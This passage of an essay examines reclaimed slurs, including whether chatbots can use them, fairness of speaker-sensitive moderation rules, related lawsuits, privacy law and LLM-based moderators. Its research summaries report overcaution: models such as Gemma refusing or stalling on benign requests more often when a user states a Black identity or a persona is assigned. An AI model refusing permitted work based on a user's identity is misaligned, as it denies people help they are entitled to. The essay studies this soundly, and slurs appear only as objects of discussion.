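The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some test users but not others, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, only five for each group, and some were close to caricature. But the experiment shows that information about a user can affect whether a model refuses a request. GPT-3.5 also seemed to infer politics from other facts, treating Black users more like liberals and fans of some football teams more like conservatives. A chatbot that handled slurs this way might treat a user as gay because of her taste in music.

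In a more recent study, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with an introduction such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", some had no introduction, and some gave the instructions in African American or Singaporean English. Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Google's Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. Gemma hardly ever refused when the instructions were in dialect.

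Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety filters that react to explicit identity terms, though their own breakdown suggests the cause is less clear. Of the 1,743 replies they counted as refusals, only 38 were outright, and the white user got more of those (15) than any other user. In the rest, Gemma typically asked for the full prompt or made conversation instead of completing the sentence.

This happened 630 times for the Black user, about 29% of his requests, compared with 95 times (4%) when the prompt had no introduction. The totals imply an average of about 19% for the white and Singaporean users who introduced themselves. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from opening with any biography. The gap between the Black and white users still matters because their prompts differed by only one word, and the Black user had to ask again more often.

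*CompAIssionate Other* (2026) tests disclosures of identity by people in distress, a setting where a refusal could do more harm. Six models answered the same posts with and without a stated identity. On 654 posts about suicidal thoughts, refusal rates for users who said they were students ranged from 0.6% to 17.7% between models in one set-up, and from 0% to 4.4% in another. These ranges show how much refusal rates can vary with the model and set-up even when the stated identity is the same. They aren't evidence of bias, because being a student is not a marginalised identity.

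Sometimes the identity belongs to a persona assigned to the model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 15 personas, such as a Black person or a transgender woman, and asked them to classify texts. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to rate how offensive a text was. Across the tasks, the Black persona led to the most refusals and the white persona to the second most, ahead of the transgender and Muslim personas, so some models may have learned to avoid race as a topic.

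Newer models were generally less affected by personas, but not in every family. Google's Gemma-7B refused 0.2% of requests to rate offensiveness, while the later Gemma2-9B refused 13.2%. Nearly all of Gemma2-9B's refusals disappeared when it had no persona. Playwrights who ask a chatbot to voice a Black or trans character could therefore get very different results depending on the model.

A direct test of how chatbots treat reclaimed slurs would not be hard to design. Researchers could write each of the three kinds of request once with a slur and once with a neutral word, and have the user claim to be in-group, claim to be out-group, or say nothing, for a total of 18 versions. If the request for a toast succeeded with the neutral word and failed with "dyke", the word would be the cause. The researchers would need to count disclaimers and replies that replaced the slur without saying so, as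 well as refusals. They would also need to include hostile requests, to check that a chatbot that refused less didn't also write more abuse.

### The chatbot as speaker

A chatbot belongs to none of the groups that slurs target, so it can never reclaim a slur if only group members can. But philosophers explain this restriction in different ways, and their explanations have different consequences for chatbots.

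On Anderson and Lepore's account, a chatbot has no exemption from the ban on slurs. Since the ban can extend to quotation, even the archivist's transcript might violate it. The gym-goer could try to exempt the chatbot, as the bandmates did with their white drummer. She can't do so on behalf of every lesbian, though nobody else is there to overhear a private chat.

It is also questionable whether a social ban applies to software. People don't blame a word processor for the slurs in a novel, but a coach that replies to users is less like a word processor, and people who saw a screenshot of it using a slur would probably blame the company that made the coach.

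On Bianchi's account, listeners have to recognise the slur as an echo, and the speaker's group membership usually helps them do so. A chatbot has no such membership, and it is unclear whether it has any attitude to convey. But if the listener's recognition is what matters, the gym-goer has several clues. She chose the word herself, she asked for encouragement, and she may know that the developer forbids hateful content. A stranger who sees only "Ten more, you big dyke" has none of this information.

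If insiders are people who share a community's activities and habits of speech, even a chatbot that talks to the same lesbian every day is a poor candidate, because it has a relationship with one member and takes little part in the life of the group. On the same afternoon, the same product may be helping a Pride organiser's hostile neighbour write a complaint. Herbert and Kukla's view leaves slightly more room for a chatbot to be an insider, because they think that depends partly on whether the group recognises you as one. A group of drag queens could include a chatbot in their group chat and treat it as one of them, but their acceptance would make it an insider only in that chat.

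On Jeshion's account, whether a chatbot can use a reclaimed slur depends on the word. It can use "queer" because the community has offered the word to everybody. A chatbot could only imitate the comradeship that the n-word expresses in its friendly sense, because it faces no discrimination. "Dyke" is harder to classify because it is only partly reclaimed.

### Writing for somebody else

If the chatbot drafts the birthday toast with the phrase "us old dykes", "us" refers to the woman giving the toast and her friends. Whether the toast insults anyone depends on her relationship with Jo and the guests. The chatbot's role is closer to a speechwriter's, and a straight speechwriter could write the line without claiming to be a lesbian. If the chatbot said "us old dykes" on its own behalf, it would be falsely claiming to belong to the group.

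Similarly, when a character in a play about a 1950s lesbian bar uses the word, the playwright is responsible for including it. The line may still offend someone in the audience, but offending people is different from insulting them, as Davis and McCready argue.

A request for a story can also be a pretext for getting abusive text. Someone who asks for a scene in which a bigot spends two pages explaining what is wrong with dykes can delete the stage directions and post the rest. A chatbot therefore has to consider how the text would read outside the story. Unlike the affectionate toast to Jo, the bigot's speech would be abuse there too.

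Repeating a user's description of herself falls somewhere between drafting and speaking. "You said you're the only dyke in your office" attributes the word to her and acknowledges what she said. "Well done, you big dyke" uses the word directly, though at her request. On the echo account, the first sentence is safer because its source is obvious. On a strict view of the ban, both are violations. However, putting "you said" before the word every time would soon become tiresome.

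### Whether it should agree

The first reason for a chatbot to call a user a dyke when she asks is that she has authority over what she is called. Substituting "lesbian" can be inaccurate as well as prim, because the word may not mean quite the same thing to her. It would be worse for a company to make her prove her sexuality before its chatbot would joke with her.

Lying about identity also gains a user very little, because anybody can type a slur without help. A chatbot contributes more when it writes fluent abuse around the word, and it can often recognise that from the request itself. This argument is strongest for the book list and the toast. It is weaker for the teenager with the screenshot, because he wants to show the word in a well-known product's reply, which he can't do by typing it himself.

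Opponents can reply that the value of a reclaimed slur depends on who uses it. A friend who calls the user a dyke may have had the word shouted at her too, whereas the chatbot is a commercial product imitating that friendship. The user may enjoy the imitation, but other lesbians could reasonably object to a company selling it.

Chatbots may also imitate in-group speech poorly. Chance and Chang found that when models explained why posts reclaimed the n-word, they wrote vaguely about "communities" and "empowerment" and didn't name Black people as the community unless the prompt emphasised in-group use. The models had a richer vocabulary for how slurs hurt people than for how communities use them. Explaining a post is a different task from joining in a joke, but the finding gives some reason to expect clumsy imitation.

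The objections are much weaker against the toast than against the gym coach, and they are strongest for the n-word, which many Black people don't want any outsider to use. A developer could reasonably have its chatbot decline to address anyone by that word, even though this would disappoint some sincere users. The chatbot could tell the user that it won't use the word and keep counting their sets.

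## Is it fair for a rule to depend on the speaker's identity?

If a Pride organiser and her hostile neighbour both post "The queers have taken over the park again," a speaker-sensitive rule keeps her post and removes his. Supporters would say this is fair because she was joking and he was attacking people. He could reply that they posted the same words and that the platform punished him for being straight.

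### The case for a speaker-sensitive rule

Fairness means treating like cases alike, and supporters of rules that depend on the speaker's identity think that using a slur is a different act depending on who says it. If a slur usually insults people when an outsider says it but not when a member of the targeted group does, a ban treats both uses the same. Most of the ban's mistakes then affect the people the word targets, because they have many more harmless reasons to use it.

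According to Cardiff University's *What's to ban* (2020), Facebook censored a 2017 post in which the lawyer Brooke Oliver described winning the trademark case for Dykes on Bikes. A year later, Instagram removed a post featuring Zoe Leonard's 1992 poem "I want a president". The essay argues that such removals push out people who rely on social media for support and make it harder to tell the history of movements for equality. It also argues that banning a slur outright helps keep it harmful, because the ban hides reclaimed uses from the public, and a slur loses its power only if many people see and accept those uses.

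In *Why Can't I Say That Word Too?*, Simon Tam, who founded the band The Slants, argues that people who complain of a double standard treat words as a resource that everybody should be able to use equally. He thinks what matters is whether they share in the relationship that changed the word. Similarly, a stranger who calls a woman by her husband's pet name for her can hardly complain of unequal treatment when she objects.

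Bianca Cepollaro concedes more to the critics. In *The Moral Status of the Reclamation of Slurs*, she compares reclamation to affirmative action and extends the comparison to charges of "reverse racism". Her example is a 2017 television debate in which Tucker Carlson asked Lisa Durden why Black Lives Matter had held a Black-only event if it opposed excluding people by race. Durden replied that white people had been excluding others for hundreds of years. Cepollaro thinks both had a point, because such an event would be wrong in an ideal society but is acceptable as a temporary remedy in an unjust one.

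Her defence is harder to apply to a platform's rule than to reclamation. She notes that affirmative action can seem paternalistic because authorities usually impose it from above, whereas the targeted group and its allies carry out reclamation themselves. A company also imposes a speaker-sensitive rule from above, and its managers may include few members of the group.

### The case for one rule for everybody

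A judge considered this question directly in an American employment dispute. In June 2007, journalists at Fox's television station in Philadelphia were discussing a story about a symbolic burial of the n-word by a youth group of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Tom Burlington, a white anchor, asked whether this meant they could finally say the word, and said it in full. Nobody present thought he meant it as an insult, but some colleagues were offended, and he repeated it while explaining himself to them. The station suspended him and never put him back on the air. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, including against white employees.

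In *Burlington v. News Corporation* (2010), Judge Surrick asked whether an employer may enforce the social norm that Black people can say the n-word but white people can't. He accepted that the word's history explains why people react differently to Black and white speakers, but he found nothing in Title VII that lets an employer act on this difference. He reasoned that Congress passed the law to counter social norms about race, and that an exception would require courts to decide which of those norms were good.

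He also found evidence that the station had applied its policy unevenly. A Black colleague typed the word three times in an email to managers about what Burlington had said, and the station did not discipline him. When managers asked Burlington for his account and he repeated the word, they cut the meeting short. The general manager, asked under oath whether the policy had exceptions, eventually said he didn't know.

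Surrick sent the case to trial, where Burlington lost. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former TV anchor loses N-word lawsuit* (2015), an all-white jury took less than three hours to decide that the station had not fired him for racial reasons. The verdict concerned the station's motives, so it did not establish that an employer may have a different rule for each race.

Members of a targeted group can also sue employers that ban a slur for everyone. In *Murray v. Verizon Wireless, LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2025), a Black employee sued after Verizon fired him for muttering the n-word twice following a disagreement with a white colleague. Judge Gail Weilheimer ruled for Verizon. HR Dive reports that she rejected the idea that employees may use any slur that applies to their own group. Under such a rule, she wrote, a manager would have to find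 out who was Jewish or gay, and asking would lead to "more discrimination, not less."

Verizon's records in the case list 16 employees with confirmed uses of the word. Verizon fired five of the eight Black employees and gave the other three a final warning. It fired all eight of the remaining employees, one of whom had not stated a race. This is only weak evidence of leniency towards Black employees, because if Verizon had picked three of the 16 at random for a warning, all three would have been Black about one time in ten.

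Such leniency can lead to a lawsuit. Verizon New York fired Peter Kelly, a white technician, after a co-worker overheard him use a variant of the slur over an open phone line. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Backs Trial for Verizon Employee Fired for Overheard Slur* (2025) reports that a federal judge thought a jury could find that the company had applied its zero-tolerance policy differently by race, though the judge called it a "close call". Spezzamonte's *Ex-Verizon Employee's Race Bias Suit Over Slur Alive For Now* (2025) reports that the evidence included the company's different treatment of a Black employee who had used the same word.

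Title VII covers employers and does not govern how a platform moderates its users' posts. The two settings also differ in practice. A phone shop loses little by banning slurs on the sales floor, because employees don't need them to do their jobs. A platform hosts conversations between friends, where people often use reclaimed slurs.

Supporters can also deny that a speaker-sensitive rule is a double standard. "People may reclaim slurs that target their own group" is one rule for everybody, just as "open only your own letters" is one rule for neighbours who receive different letters. This is a good answer to the charge that the rule favours particular groups. But for any one word, the rule lets some people use it and forbids others because of their race or sexuality, which was Surrick's objection.

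### Equal decisions or equal error rates

Two definitions of fairness make the disagreement more precise. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) tests toxicity classifiers by swapping identity terms within a text, for example by changing "gay" to "straight", and checking whether the score changes. The same idea works for speakers. A platform would keep the words the same, change only the author's group, and check that it made the same decision:

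decision(words, in-group author) = decision(words, out-group author), for all words

A speaker-sensitive rule fails this test by design. The other definition compares false positive rates, and requires a platform to remove the same share of each group's harmless posts:

P(removal | harmless, in-group author) = P(removal | harmless, out-group author)

Suppose members of a group write 100 posts, outsiders write another 100, and 40 posts in each set contain a slur. Of the members' 40 posts with the slur, 36 are harmless and four are harmful. Of the outsiders' 40, four are harmless and 36 are harmful. All the other posts are harmless, so members wrote 96 harmless posts and outsiders wrote 64. The table compares four rules that a platform could use.

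| What the platform removes | Members' harmless posts removed | Outsiders' harmless posts removed | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post with the slur | 36 of 96 (37.5%) | 4 of 64 (6.25%) | 0 of 40 |
| Nothing | 0 of 96 | 0 of 64 | 40 of 40 |
| Outsiders' posts with the slur | 0 of 96 | 4 of 64 (6.25%) | 4 of 40 |
| Outsiders' posts with the slur, and a random sixth of members' | 6 of 96 (6.25%) | 4 of 64 (6.25%) | About 3 of 40 |

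The first rule gives the same result whoever is speaking, but it is six times as likely to remove a member's harmless post as an outsider's. Removing nothing satisfies both definitions, but it leaves up all the abuse.

Any rule that ignores identity and is stricter about posts with the slur wrongly removes a larger share of members' posts than of outsiders', even if it removes only some of those posts. Suppose the platform removes a fraction *q* of the posts with the slur and a fraction *r* of those without it. Its false positive rate is (36*q* + 60*r*)/96 for members and (4*q* + 60*r*)/64 for outsiders. The rates are equal only if *q* = *r*, which means that the slur makes no difference to the decision, and the members' rate is higher whenever *q* > *r*.

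This happens because the slur appears in a larger share of members' harmless posts than of outsiders'. The shares could be equal by coincidence, for instance if members rarely used the word, but they will usually differ when members mostly use the slur in a friendly way and outsiders mostly use it with hostility.

The third rule makes eight mistakes, compared with 40 for each of the first two. Its false positive rates still differ, but this time the rate is higher for outsiders. The fourth rule makes the rates equal, but mainly by deleting six randomly chosen harmless posts by members, which helps nobody. A large gap in false positive rates is a good reason to investigate a rule, but closing the gap exactly is a poor goal. The better argument for the third rule is that it makes fewer mistakes.

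Opponents can object that the example counts most members' uses of the slur as harmless, which is the very point they dispute. If every use were harmful, no matter who wrote it, the first rule would have no false positives and the two definitions would no longer conflict. The mathematics therefore can't settle the argument without evidence about whether the speaker's identity changes the harm.

### What exposure to slurs does

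Hate speech and discriminatory language affect bystanders as well as the people they target. According to Cardiff University, the short-term effects include discomfort and anger, and the long-term effects include fear, stress, low self-esteem and depression. Its sources include diary studies of everyday sexism by Janet Swim and colleagues and a study of the racism that African American college students encountered.

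This evidence is a serious reason to remove hostile slurs, but it is less useful for judging reclaimed ones. Diaries record real incidents, in which a slur usually comes with a hostile speaker and perhaps a threat, so they can't isolate the effect of the word.

Experiments can vary one element at a time. Chance and colleagues' annotators were much more likely to want a post with the n-word reported when they assumed an outsider had written it, but this doesn't show that the post hurt them more.

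Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) describes seven studies in which Gloria Cheng, Jennifer Whitson and Cynthia Wang tested how people react to seeing someone reclaim a slur. In most of the studies, participants saw a member of a stigmatised group either reclaim a slur ("I'm a [slur]") or reject it ("I'm not a [slur]"). One study used a post on X by a Latino man, and another used an invented slur for an invented ethnic group so that participants could have no existing feelings about the word. Participants rated the slur as less negative after seeing someone reclaim it.

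However, participants also rated the person who reclaimed the slur as less likable and less deserving of a job or promotion. In one study, participants thought they were chatting with a woman called Minji, whose blog title either reclaimed or rejected a slur for Asians. Those who saw her reclaim the slur were less willing to let her lead a later task. The backlash came mainly from participants who most strongly believed that existing social hierarchies were fair.

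The studies support the claim that reclamation weakens a slur, the long-term benefit on which Cepollaro's defence depends. They don't show that reclaimed slurs are painless. Both groups of participants saw the slur, so the studies don't compare either version with not seeing it. Participants also rated how negative the word seemed, not how upset they were, and they did not necessarily belong to the group it targeted.

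Some members of a targeted group object to in-group use of slurs. Apart from Murray himself, the first person to report his muttered n-word to Verizon's human resources department was a Black colleague. Weilheimer argued that members of a group have different sensitivities and that such language could reasonably offend any of them. One complaint can't show how common such objections are, and Murray was venting frustration rather than greeting a friend. But a platform that treats every in-group use as harmless will sometimes overlook offense to the people it most wants to protect.

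The evidence supports treating the speaker's identity as relevant to harm, but not as the only relevant factor. Researchers could test this directly by showing members of the group the same reclaimed slur from an insider, an outsider and an unidentified speaker, and measuring their distress.

### Hard cases

The simplest rule that depends on the speaker's identity lets members of a group use slurs for that group. It works for the Pride organiser, but it needs changes or exceptions in several kinds of case.

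A woman with a Black father and a white mother might look white to strangers and use the n-word in a post the way her father's family uses it. A platform that judges identity by appearance will remove her post, and one that judges it by ancestry will need to know about her parents. A platform that requires the community to accept her would have to decide whose acceptance counts. If a platform takes her word that she is Black, other users might accuse it of protecting a white woman.

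American courts have had trouble with similar questions. *Racial Epithets and Title VII Hostile Work Environment Claims* (Harpalani and Waggoner, 2026) discusses a case in which two Black truck drivers said that their supervisors abused them but spoke politely to white colleagues. The trial court rejected this comparison because the drivers had not shown that they knew their colleagues' race. It reasoned that somebody who seems white may have enough African ancestry to identify as African American. In 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the decision, holding that the drivers did not need to prove how their colleagues identified.

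The appeals court's solution works because the drivers' claim was about how supervisors treated people who seemed white. A rule that depends on the speaker's identity can't rely on appearances in the same way. The woman with the Black father may have heard the n-word used against her family all her life, however she looks to a moderator.

*Who Reclaims Slurs?* argues that outsiders can sometimes reclaim a slur successfully. If so, a strict membership rule would remove some harmless posts. One example might be a post by a white drummer whose Black bandmates welcome his use of the n-word. A platform could accept these removals to keep the rule simple, but it could no longer justify the rule by saying that it removes only harmful uses.

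The rule can also fail when one group member attacks another. One of the truck drivers' supervisors was Black, and the drivers said he also called them "monkey". The trial court treated his race as a reason to doubt that the remark was racial. The appeals court disagreed, because people can discriminate against members of their own race. It let the harassment claim proceed without deciding whether the drivers' account was true. Harpalani and Waggoner add that a harasser's race may matter in some circumstances.

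Troutman's *Federal Jury Rejects Supervisor's "Same Race" Defense* describes another case, in which a supervisor told an employee of his own race that she and a colleague were bright but acted like n-words at inappropriate times. She cried in the bathroom for 45 minutes. He told the court that he had meant it as "tough love" and that he might affectionately call an old friend by the same word. The jury rejected his defence. Even if he does use the word affectionately with friends, here he was criticising a subordinate. A fair rule would have to consider what the speaker is doing as well as the speaker's group.

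A rule that lets everybody reclaim slurs for their own group also applies to majority groups. It lets a white person call himself a "cracker", as one performer did in the American rap battle that Meta restored. Tam thinks people rarely reclaim slurs for powerful groups, because there is no inequality to give the reclamation meaning. The word can still be a harmless joke, so there is little reason to remove it from the rapper's post.

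Cepollaro's argument supports a narrower rule, since it justifies pride as a temporary remedy for injustice. She warns that positive words for a group can be harmful, as "Aryan" was when the Nazis used it. A platform could address that danger by removing claims of racial superiority, however they are worded. It would then not need to decide which groups are oppressed enough to reclaim a slur, which varies between countries and can change over time.

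The hardest case may be somebody who is not publicly out. A gay man might have told five friends that he is gay and joke with them in an online group using the f-slur. If the platform goes by what users declare on their profiles, he must either come out to his family and employer or stop making the joke. A straight man does not face this choice. A rule meant to help gay users would therefore work best for those who already feel safe being out.

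### Privacy and the risk of outing

A platform could ask users for their identity, require proof of it, or infer it from their behaviour. Each option creates a record that may endanger users. Hackers could publish a database of gay users, an employee could look up an acquaintance, and the police in a country that criminalises same-sex relationships could demand the data.

Requiring proof of identity is the least practical option. Most people have no document that states their sexual orientation. A platform that accepted photographs, family records or testimony from friends would collect far more sensitive information than it needed. It would also have to decide what counted as enough evidence, the kind of inquiry Weilheimer thought would increase discrimination.

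Inferring identity avoids these questions, but applying the rule could then expose people who have chosen not to disclose theirs. If the gay man and his straight friend post the same joke and the platform removes only the friend's, anybody in the group who knows the rule can guess why, even if the platform keeps the inferred identity secret.

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, and data about their sex life or sexual orientation. It covers religious beliefs, political opinions and health too. The law has ten exceptions, of which three are most relevant to a platform:

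- The user gives explicit consent for a specified purpose.
- The user has "manifestly made public" the data.
- The processing is necessary for a substantial public interest, under a law that is proportionate and protects the user's rights.

The remaining exceptions cover employment and social security law, protecting the life of someone who cannot consent, certain non-profit organisations' records of their own members, legal claims, health care, public health, and archives or research. The platform also needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, as it does for a user's email address.

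The obvious legal basis for a profile setting that lets users tell moderators "I am LGBTQ+" would be consent, which the GDPR requires to be freely given. Users may not feel free to refuse if they expect to lose posts as a result. The platform would have a stronger case for relying on consent if it offered other ways to explain a post and used the setting only for moderation.

The exception for public data would probably cover a woman who describes herself as a lesbian in a public biography. It would be much harder to apply to the man who came out to five friends in a closed group. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation, obtained from outside its platform, for personalised advertising. The case concerned advertising rather than moderation, but it suggests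 that a public statement doesn't give a company general permission to investigate the subject further.

Inferences can also count as sensitive data. In 2022 the same court held that publishing the name of a person's partner can indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, and that Article 9 covers such information. It said in another case involving Meta, in 2023, that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. A platform that guessed its users' sexuality from flags and pronouns would therefore probably need an exception even when its guesses were wrong.

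A speaker-sensitive system is still possible in Europe under these rules, but they favour one that lets users volunteer information about their identity over one that guesses. A system that relies on volunteered information would still make mistakes when members of a group don't disclose their identity or outsiders falsely claim it.

### From race-blind rules to group-aware ones

Platforms face a similar choice about the targets of abuse. A group-blind rule treats insults to white people and Black people the same, while a group-aware rule gives some groups more protection. Neither rule depends on the speaker's identity, but the disagreement is again about whether it is fair to treat groups the same when the harm differs.

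Facebook followed a group-blind approach for years. According to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020), these "race-blind" practices made the company more vigilant about slurs against white users, while it flagged and deleted innocuous posts by people of colour. A rule that ignored race therefore led to mistakes that affected some racial groups more than others, much like the first rule in the numerical example.

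In 2020 Facebook began changing its detection software through the WoW Project, short for "worst of the worst". Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech* reports that the name referred to hatred of Black, Muslim, biracial, Jewish and LGBTQ people, which the software would give the highest priority. Engineers gave low priority to contemptuous comments about "whites", "men" and "Americans".

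The Volokh Conspiracy's *Facebook Discriminating Against Whites, Males, Americans in Its "Hate Speech" Policy* objects to a change in which attacks Facebook's software looked for first. Facebook could answer that it still classed attacks on these groups as hate speech and that users could still report them. Prioritizing some attacks is a reasonable way to use limited resources if they do more damage, but it means that two people who break the same rule face different chances of having a post removed.

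After an internal debate, Facebook executives settled for half-measures instead of the whole plan, according to a November 2021 *Washington Post* investigation that IBW21 republished. People familiar with the debate said this left minorities more likely to encounter derogatory and racist language on the site.

Meta's January 2025 policy changes allowed more hostile statements about several groups. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) describes training materials that listed "Black people are more violent than whites" and "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as examples of posts that users could now publish. The policy's exception allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill was also group-aware, but it gave LGBTQ people less protection, whereas the 2020 project had given them more.

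In April 2025, the Oversight Board asked Meta to identify how its hate speech policy changes might harm LGBTQ people and to report its progress every six months, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*. The Board also recommended that the policy drop "transgenderism", a word many trans people consider hostile. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning* reports that in March 2026 Meta was still "assessing feasibility". Replacing the word would make the policy sound more neutral, but users could still call gay and trans people mentally ill.

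## Rules that do not need the speaker's identity

A platform can judge a post without asking who wrote it. It can consider, for example, whom the slur targets, the rest of the conversation, the community where the post appears, or what each reader wants to see. It can also respond with something milder than removal. The Pride organiser's boast, "The queers have taken over the park again," is a hard test for all of these approaches because her hostile neighbour posted the same words.

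### Whom the slur targets

A target-based rule removes slurs aimed at other people and leaves up slurs that people apply to themselves. It would keep "I'm the only dyke in my office" and remove "You ugly dyke" from the comments under a stranger's photograph. The platform needs only the text, because the rule depends on whether the writer is talking about herself, not on whether she is a lesbian.

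In *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, Goldzycher and Schneider (2022) built a version of this rule from a natural language inference model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. For example, "Anna owned a car" follows from "Anna sold her car". Their system takes a post as the first statement and "That contains hate speech" as the second. It labels the post as hate speech if the model gives at least a 50% probability that the second follows from the first. The model had no training on hate speech, but it classified 79.4% of HateCheck's 3,728 test sentences correctly, compared with 76.6% for Perspective.

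The system got 27 of the 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs right. The researchers therefore added another statement, "This text is about myself." If the model classifies this statement as also following from the post, the system cancels the hate label. With this change, it classified 53 of the 81 sentences correctly, or 65.4%.

The override can only cancel a hate label, so every new mistake lets abuse through. Accuracy on hateful slurs did not change, but it fell by 10 percentage points on implicit insults, five on hatred phrased as a question and three on direct threats. People often make threats in the first person, which may explain the errors there. Across the whole collection, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, or about 26 sentences. This equals the gain on reclaimed slurs alone, because corrections on the other sentences, many of them to harmless swearing, were roughly cancelled out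 by new mistakes.

The model was also poor at recognising when a text was about its writer. To test this, Goldzycher and Schneider treated every reclaimed slur in HateCheck as self-referential and every other sentence as not. By that standard, the model's recall was 42% and its precision 28%. The standard is too harsh, because some reclaimed slurs refer to friends and some of the other sentences are about their writers. Changing "myself" to "us" raised recall to 69% but cut precision to below 10%.

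The researchers designed the override to fix errors they had found with HateCheck, so they also tested it on ETHOS, a collection of YouTube and Reddit comments. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.3%, but they do not report how much of the gain came from reclaimed slurs. HateCheck results can carry over poorly to real comments. Another of the researchers' filters raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on HateCheck posts that quote hatred to condemn it, but made no difference on ETHOS.

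Goldzycher and Schneider acknowledge that people also reclaim slurs by using them to describe other people. A niece who writes proudly about her dyke aunties is not describing herself, so the override would not help her. But it could help someone who writes "I'm embarrassed to share a street with dykes", which is about the writer but still contemptuous.

A platform could protect friendly uses by removing a slur aimed at a particular person only if that person reports it. The white drummer's comment to his Black bandmate would then stay up unless the bandmate reported it. The rule would also stop trolls from getting a post removed by reporting it in large numbers. But some victims are too frightened to report abuse, and others never see it.

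The organiser's post reveals a different gap, because "the queers" refers to a group and the sentence does not show whether the writer belongs to it. A platform that removes slurs about groups unless the writer is clearly included would take down both posts, while one that removes only slurs aimed at individuals would leave both up.

### A written policy and the whole conversation

A platform can also give a language model its rules in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models made for this purpose, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and borderline examples.

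A policy could prohibit using slurs to express contempt for a person or group, but allow them in self-description, friendly teasing, quotation and condemnation. It could list the niece's post as an allowed example. The platform could then change the rule by editing the text instead of training a new model. The guide suggests sending ambiguous cases to human reviewers, but notes that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at a particular task.

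Policy-following models do well at detecting hate speech in general. *CoPE* (2025) reports that a small model of this kind had an F1 score of 91% on its developers' own test set, compared with 87% for GPT-4o. But the small model's precision was 89%, compared with 97% for GPT-4o, so a larger share of the posts it flagged were harmless. It could therefore be the worse choice for people who use reclaimed slurs, despite its higher F1 score.

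Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, gave seven models the definitions that the social network Bluesky uses for its moderation labels. They compared the models' answers with decisions by Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers. On posts where all the humans agreed, the models wrongly flagged about 4% to 9% of harmless posts as rude, but at most about 2% as intolerant or threatening. Bluesky's definition of rudeness includes "crude language", which could cover a lot of friendly teasing. Posts on which everyone agrees are also easier to judge than most posts containing reclaimed slurs.

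Chance and Chang found that defining reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and hurt others. They also asked models to identify how each post used the slur, choosing from eight categories such as quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech. A model needs this ability to apply a policy with exceptions. With the categories defined in the prompt, GPT-4o was right 40% of the time and Gemma 2 41%. Adding the definitions lowered WildChat's accuracy from 28% to 5%, worse than random guessing. The task is hard for people too, and the answer counted as correct was the one most community members chose.

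ShieldGemma became more lenient overall when its policy allowed reclaimed language. On posts containing the n-word, its scores fell almost as much for derogatory uses (by 0.13 on average) as for reclaimed ones (by 0.15).

In their longer prompt, Chance and Chang told the general-purpose models to assume that the author belonged to the group. A platform could assume the same about everyone and never ask about identity, but this would benefit the hostile neighbour as much as the organiser.

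OpenAI recommends asking gpt-oss-safeguard for a short reason with each decision, partly so that the platform can audit its decisions. But a model can echo the definitions in its prompt, as several did in the audit by Chance and Chang. When the prompt left out the definitions, the models more often mentioned details of the post, such as emojis and hashtags. A well-written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood a post.

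Chance and Chang showed the models each post on its own. Nobody seems to have published a test of reclaimed slurs that gives a model both a written policy and the full conversation. Results for other kinds of abuse are mixed. *Context Matters* (2025) found that information from the surrounding conversation greatly improved detection. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites some earlier studies in which extra context raised F1 by two to six points and others in which it made little difference or hurt performance. Irrelevant context can distract a model, as uninformative biographies may have done in the MultiPRIDE competition.

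Replies could help a model distinguish the two posts about the park. People might answer the organiser with "Save me a burger!" and her neighbour with "Someone should call the council." But a system that checks posts as soon as they appear has no replies to read, and a group of harassers could fake a friendly exchange.

The platform's policy may not be the only rule that applies. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a model ranks its developer's instructions above those of the companies that use it. A provider may also filter requests before the model reads them, as happened to some of the posts that Chou and colleagues submitted. They counted each blocked post as a violation, which was reasonable in their test. But if a filter blocked a reclaimed slur, the platform could not fix the mistake by rewriting its policy.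 It could avoid the filter by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

In *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, Boicel (2024) typed a Malcolm X quotation containing the n-word into ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied with a content warning and did not even name the speaker. When Boicel gave it a screenshot of the same quotation, it replied with an explanation. Boicel calls these tests "not scientific", and the model, GPT-4, is now old.

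### Rules for one community

On Reddit and Discord, volunteers run forums or servers and can add their own rules to the platform's. A lesbian book club could allow "dyke" while a parenting forum forbids it. A moderation system can apply either rule based on where a post appeared, without data on who wrote it. Moderators of a small group may know the members personally and take their identities into account, but the platform does not have to record those identities.

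Software can help apply these local rules. Chou and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 caught only 43.1% of the posts that broke a Reddit community's rules and wrongly flagged fewer than 8% of the others. In another study, researchers trained small models on comments that moderators of 15 Reddit communities had removed or kept. These models were more accurate than larger ones without that training. The moderators' decisions may have contained information missing from their written rules, but a model trained on those decisions can also learn the moderators' mistakes.

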